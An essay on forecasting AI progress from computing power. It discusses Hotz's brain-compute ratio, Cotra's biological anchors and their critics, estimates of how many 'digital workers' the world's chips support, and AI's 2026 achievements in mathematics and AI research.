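None of these models matched people at most intellectual work, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods their makers used. This is unsurprising, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random numbers. Children also seem to learn far more from each example than models do.

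Even so, the table makes Hotz's ratio much less reassuring. At 40% of their rated speed, the world's AI chips could perform all the operations used to train Grok 4 in under eleven hours, though nobody could coordinate them to do so. The chips have thousands of times too little computing power to match everyone alive, but more than enough to train a new model, and creating the first advanced AI takes only one successful training run.

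### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to get from brains to a date used training compute instead of Hotz's running totals. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody would be able to afford them. Nobody knew the first number, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors:

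- **A human lifetime:** the computation a brain performs while a person grows up.
- **Evolution:** the computation in the brains of all the animals that ever lived on the way to humans, well over a trillion times a lifetime's worth.
- **The genome:** training for a network with about as many adjustable numbers as human DNA has bytes.
- **A brain-sized network:** training for a model that needs about as much computing power to run as a brain does.

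The last anchor came in three versions, which differed in how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that runs a company might get none for a year, or about 32 million seconds, so each training example could require tens of millions of times as much computation.

Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. She then estimated how fast developers' spending would rise, how fast the price of computing would fall, and how fast better methods would reduce the computation needed. Her median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

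Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from early 2026, reviews Cotra's model and finds most of it sound. She foresaw the boom in data centres and was close on both spending and chip prices. Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She expected better methods to make each operation about 30% more effective every year, but Epoch AI measured a gain of about 200%. Because of this and a smaller underestimate of raw computing power, she expected developers' effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

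Effective computing power takes 1.8 years to rise tenfold if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and just under one year if it grows 10.7-fold. John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. The model's median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which researchers retrained six models from 2012 to 2019. By 2019, matching the 2012 program took 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise something that nobody has built. Later work found that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program had become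 an easy task.

### Yudkowsky's objection and how it looks now

Yudkowsky answered Cotra in 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, whose subtitle calls the method "The Trick That Never Works". His main objection was that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. He drew an analogy with power, since a brain runs on 20 watts but nobody would have predicted advanced AI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find quite new methods, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. If the existing methods would pay off only in the 2050s, he thought, somebody would discover better ones first, so Cotra's date was probably too late.

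Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in February 2022 and found both objections persuasive, though he thought they mostly added uncertainty to Cotra's forecast. Some of his readers reached the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky's. One accepted that AI needed new methods and inferred that it would take longer, which made Cotra's date a lower bound. Another suggested using famous unsolved problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, to judge how long such breakthroughs take, and wrote "not holding my breath". The Riemann hypothesis was proved less than five years later. AI helped to prove it, so the proof is little evidence of how quickly people make breakthroughs unaided, but the reader had chosen it as an example of something that gradual progress would not reach soon.

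Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but his reason has held up less well. Astral Codex Ten argues that developers have mostly improved AI by scaling up existing methods, with one main change in 2024, when they began letting models use much more computation on each answer. Yudkowsky had said that either existing methods would succeed early or new ones would replace them, and so far the first has happened.

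Cotra's defenders and critics now disagree about whether the biological anchors were useful. Astral Codex Ten finds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, leaving an average close to the estimate for a brain-sized network that learns over hours or days, which still looks plausible. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation advanced AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised her model, replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate.

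We can't yet tell whether the comparison predicts when AI becomes transformative, because nobody will know how much training compute advanced AI needs until somebody builds it. The past six years have tested the other half of the model, the growth of effective computing power, and the model's framework held up well once its numbers were corrected. Fast growth also makes the biological estimate less important. If effective computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, an anchor that is a thousand times too high delays the predicted date by only three years.

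The model's forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers typical. This was because Cotra used single numbers for important growth rates where she should have used ranges, as Marius Hobbhahn had noticed in his critique. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that, with a better figure for algorithmic progress, Cotra might have adjusted something else so that the result still sounded reasonable. That can't be tested, but it is a fair warning about any model with many adjustable inputs. Hotz's calculation has the same weakness, though it has fewer inputs.

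### Why no threshold stays fixed

Better training recipes, cleaner data and more efficient network designs let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. If these improvements cut the operations needed to a third each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2020 would take about 3 × 10²² in 2026. Any forecast based on when computing power will reach a fixed level will therefore give too late a date, because the level needed keeps falling.

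The model with the largest training run is not reliably the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI got more out of additional training after the main run, so GPT-5 took less computation in total. Grok 4 had more training data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

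Those improvements also take computing power. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. Figures for single training runs don't include those experiments.

The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Part of this comes from better chips and lower profit margins, but much of it comes from getting more useful work out of each operation. Human brains do not improve in this way, and Hotz's ratio counts an operation in 2026 the same as one in 2023. If the operations needed to run a model of a given ability fell threefold a year, the rate for training, the machines' effective total would grow 7.8-fold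 a year. On Hotz's estimate, they would then catch up with human brains in about four years instead of nine.

### Counting AI workers by what they produce

Dividing chips by a brain estimate is an indirect way to find out how much work machines could do. Epoch AI tried to measure the work itself, by comparing the tokens that OpenAI's models produced with the tokens a person would need for the same job. The calculation has three steps:

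1. **Output.** OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for some 10²⁵ FLOP a day at realistic efficiency. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's traffic gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.
2. **A person's day.** People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, so a day's work would take it 800,000 to 8 million.
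3. **Division.** Thinking speed gives 80 million workers, and METR's tasks give 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of **7 million digital workers**, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The same chips would make only about 100,000 workers at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and fewer than 6,000 at Hotz's 20 petaFLOPS. The difference comes from how little arithmetic a language model needs. GPT-5 needs roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second to produce tokens at the speed of human thought, about eight a second. That is 4,000 to 24,000 times less than Hotz's figure for a person. This factor is as large as the gap between machines and humanity on his measure.

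Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, reached a similar conclusion from labour costs. On tasks that models could already solve, half an hour on one H100 did an hour of expert work. A chip that ran all day would therefore do the work of six people on eight-hour shifts. The following table applies each method to the world's 33 million H100-equivalents, assuming that all of them run models and none are busy with training:

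| Way of counting | Workers per H100-equivalent | Workers worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Hotz's brain estimate | 0.05 | 1.7 million |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 1 | 33 million |
| Milkweed's labour hours | 6 | 200 million |
| Epoch AI's tokens | 15 | 480 million |

The world has about 3.6 billion human workers. By tokens, the machines are less than ten times behind.

The worker counts are no more precise than the brain estimates. They depend heavily on how much text a model has to process at once. Sevilla calculated how many tokens all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 with a large open model, Kimi K2.6, and calibrated the answer against 111 real test runs. The chips could have produced 20 billion tokens a second in reply to requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in reply to requests of 128,000. Using Epoch AI's figures for a day's work, that is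 equivalent to 220 million to 2.2 billion workers on short requests, and 5 to 54 million on the long requests an agent needs to repair a large program.

Counting the AI labour that customers already pay for gives a far lower total. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods divided the industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion by the cost of keeping an AI worker busy for 40 hours a week. It used a similar number of tokens per working day to Epoch AI, so the lower total mostly reflects how much people were buying, and at what price, rather than how much work the chips could do.

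All these methods count only work that AI can do. Seven million digital workers could not have taken over seven million jobs, because most jobs include tasks that the models fail at. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. An agent succeeds if a paying client would accept its work. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out.

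### What AI did in 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had solved another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids (Computational Complexity, 2026).

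A person still directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started in a simpler area of mathematics and steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described an attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a new related result. The world's computing power grew by only about a quarter in those three months, which is too little to explain the success. Better models, more computation spent on this one problem and Alpöge's guidance could each explain it.

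AI's ability to do AI research is a more direct test, because AI that can do this research may make later advances come sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much of this work the company's agents can do. In October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

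Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says people are still central to AI development. OpenAI estimated in September that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every day a human researcher worked, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that nobody has shown a matching rise in scientific output. Researchers ran more experiments, but they also had more chips.

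Success in mathematics and programming may not carry over to other work. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can try thousands of times and keep what works. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an AI which can do two-hour software tasks cannot necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. It expects the equivalent figure for other kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met its standard for employees when given real tasks from its office in November.

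AI has therefore not transformed the economy. But it has solved problems that the best mathematicians couldn't for generations, and it does a growing share of the research that improves AI, even though the world's AI computing power is still thousands of times smaller than humanity's on Hotz's measure. A proof or a better way to train AI has to be found only once, and finding it doesn't require anything like the computing power of 8 billion people, most of whom were never working on the problem.

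### What the ratio can still inform

The total matters more for how far AI labour can spread once it is good enough. Suppose a company trains an AI that can do any desk job, and each copy needs 20 petaFLOPS. All the world's AI chips could then run 1.7 million copies, about one for every 2,100 human workers. That is too few to replace most office staff or make the world economy grow explosively. Epoch AI has a higher estimate of 7 million, but says this is also too few to drive explosive growth, even if each one could fully replace a person. If a capable AI needs that much computing power, Hotz is right that machines would take over the world's work gradually.

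They could still take over one profession quickly. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 86,000 such copies, nearly nine times the combined staff of the leading AI companies. Those copies would compete with their own experiments for chips, which would slow them down. But if they found ways to run each copy with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips could run about 860,000, increasing the ratio of copies to people tenfold.

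Speed also matters, and a count of minds leaves it out. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times faster than a person. Their total thinking time would equal that of 50 million people, but they could finish a long chain of reasoning in a week, while 50 million people would need a year.

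Price will probably decide which jobs AI takes on first. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do a debugging task for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer's time. At such prices, demand can exceed the supply of chips. Sevilla reports that some Apple engineers may use $300 of tokens a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The Blackwell chips of late 2025 could produce 500 million a second for long requests, so software engineers alone might have used all that capacity. Other professions would then have had to wait for more chips or for models that need fewer chips.
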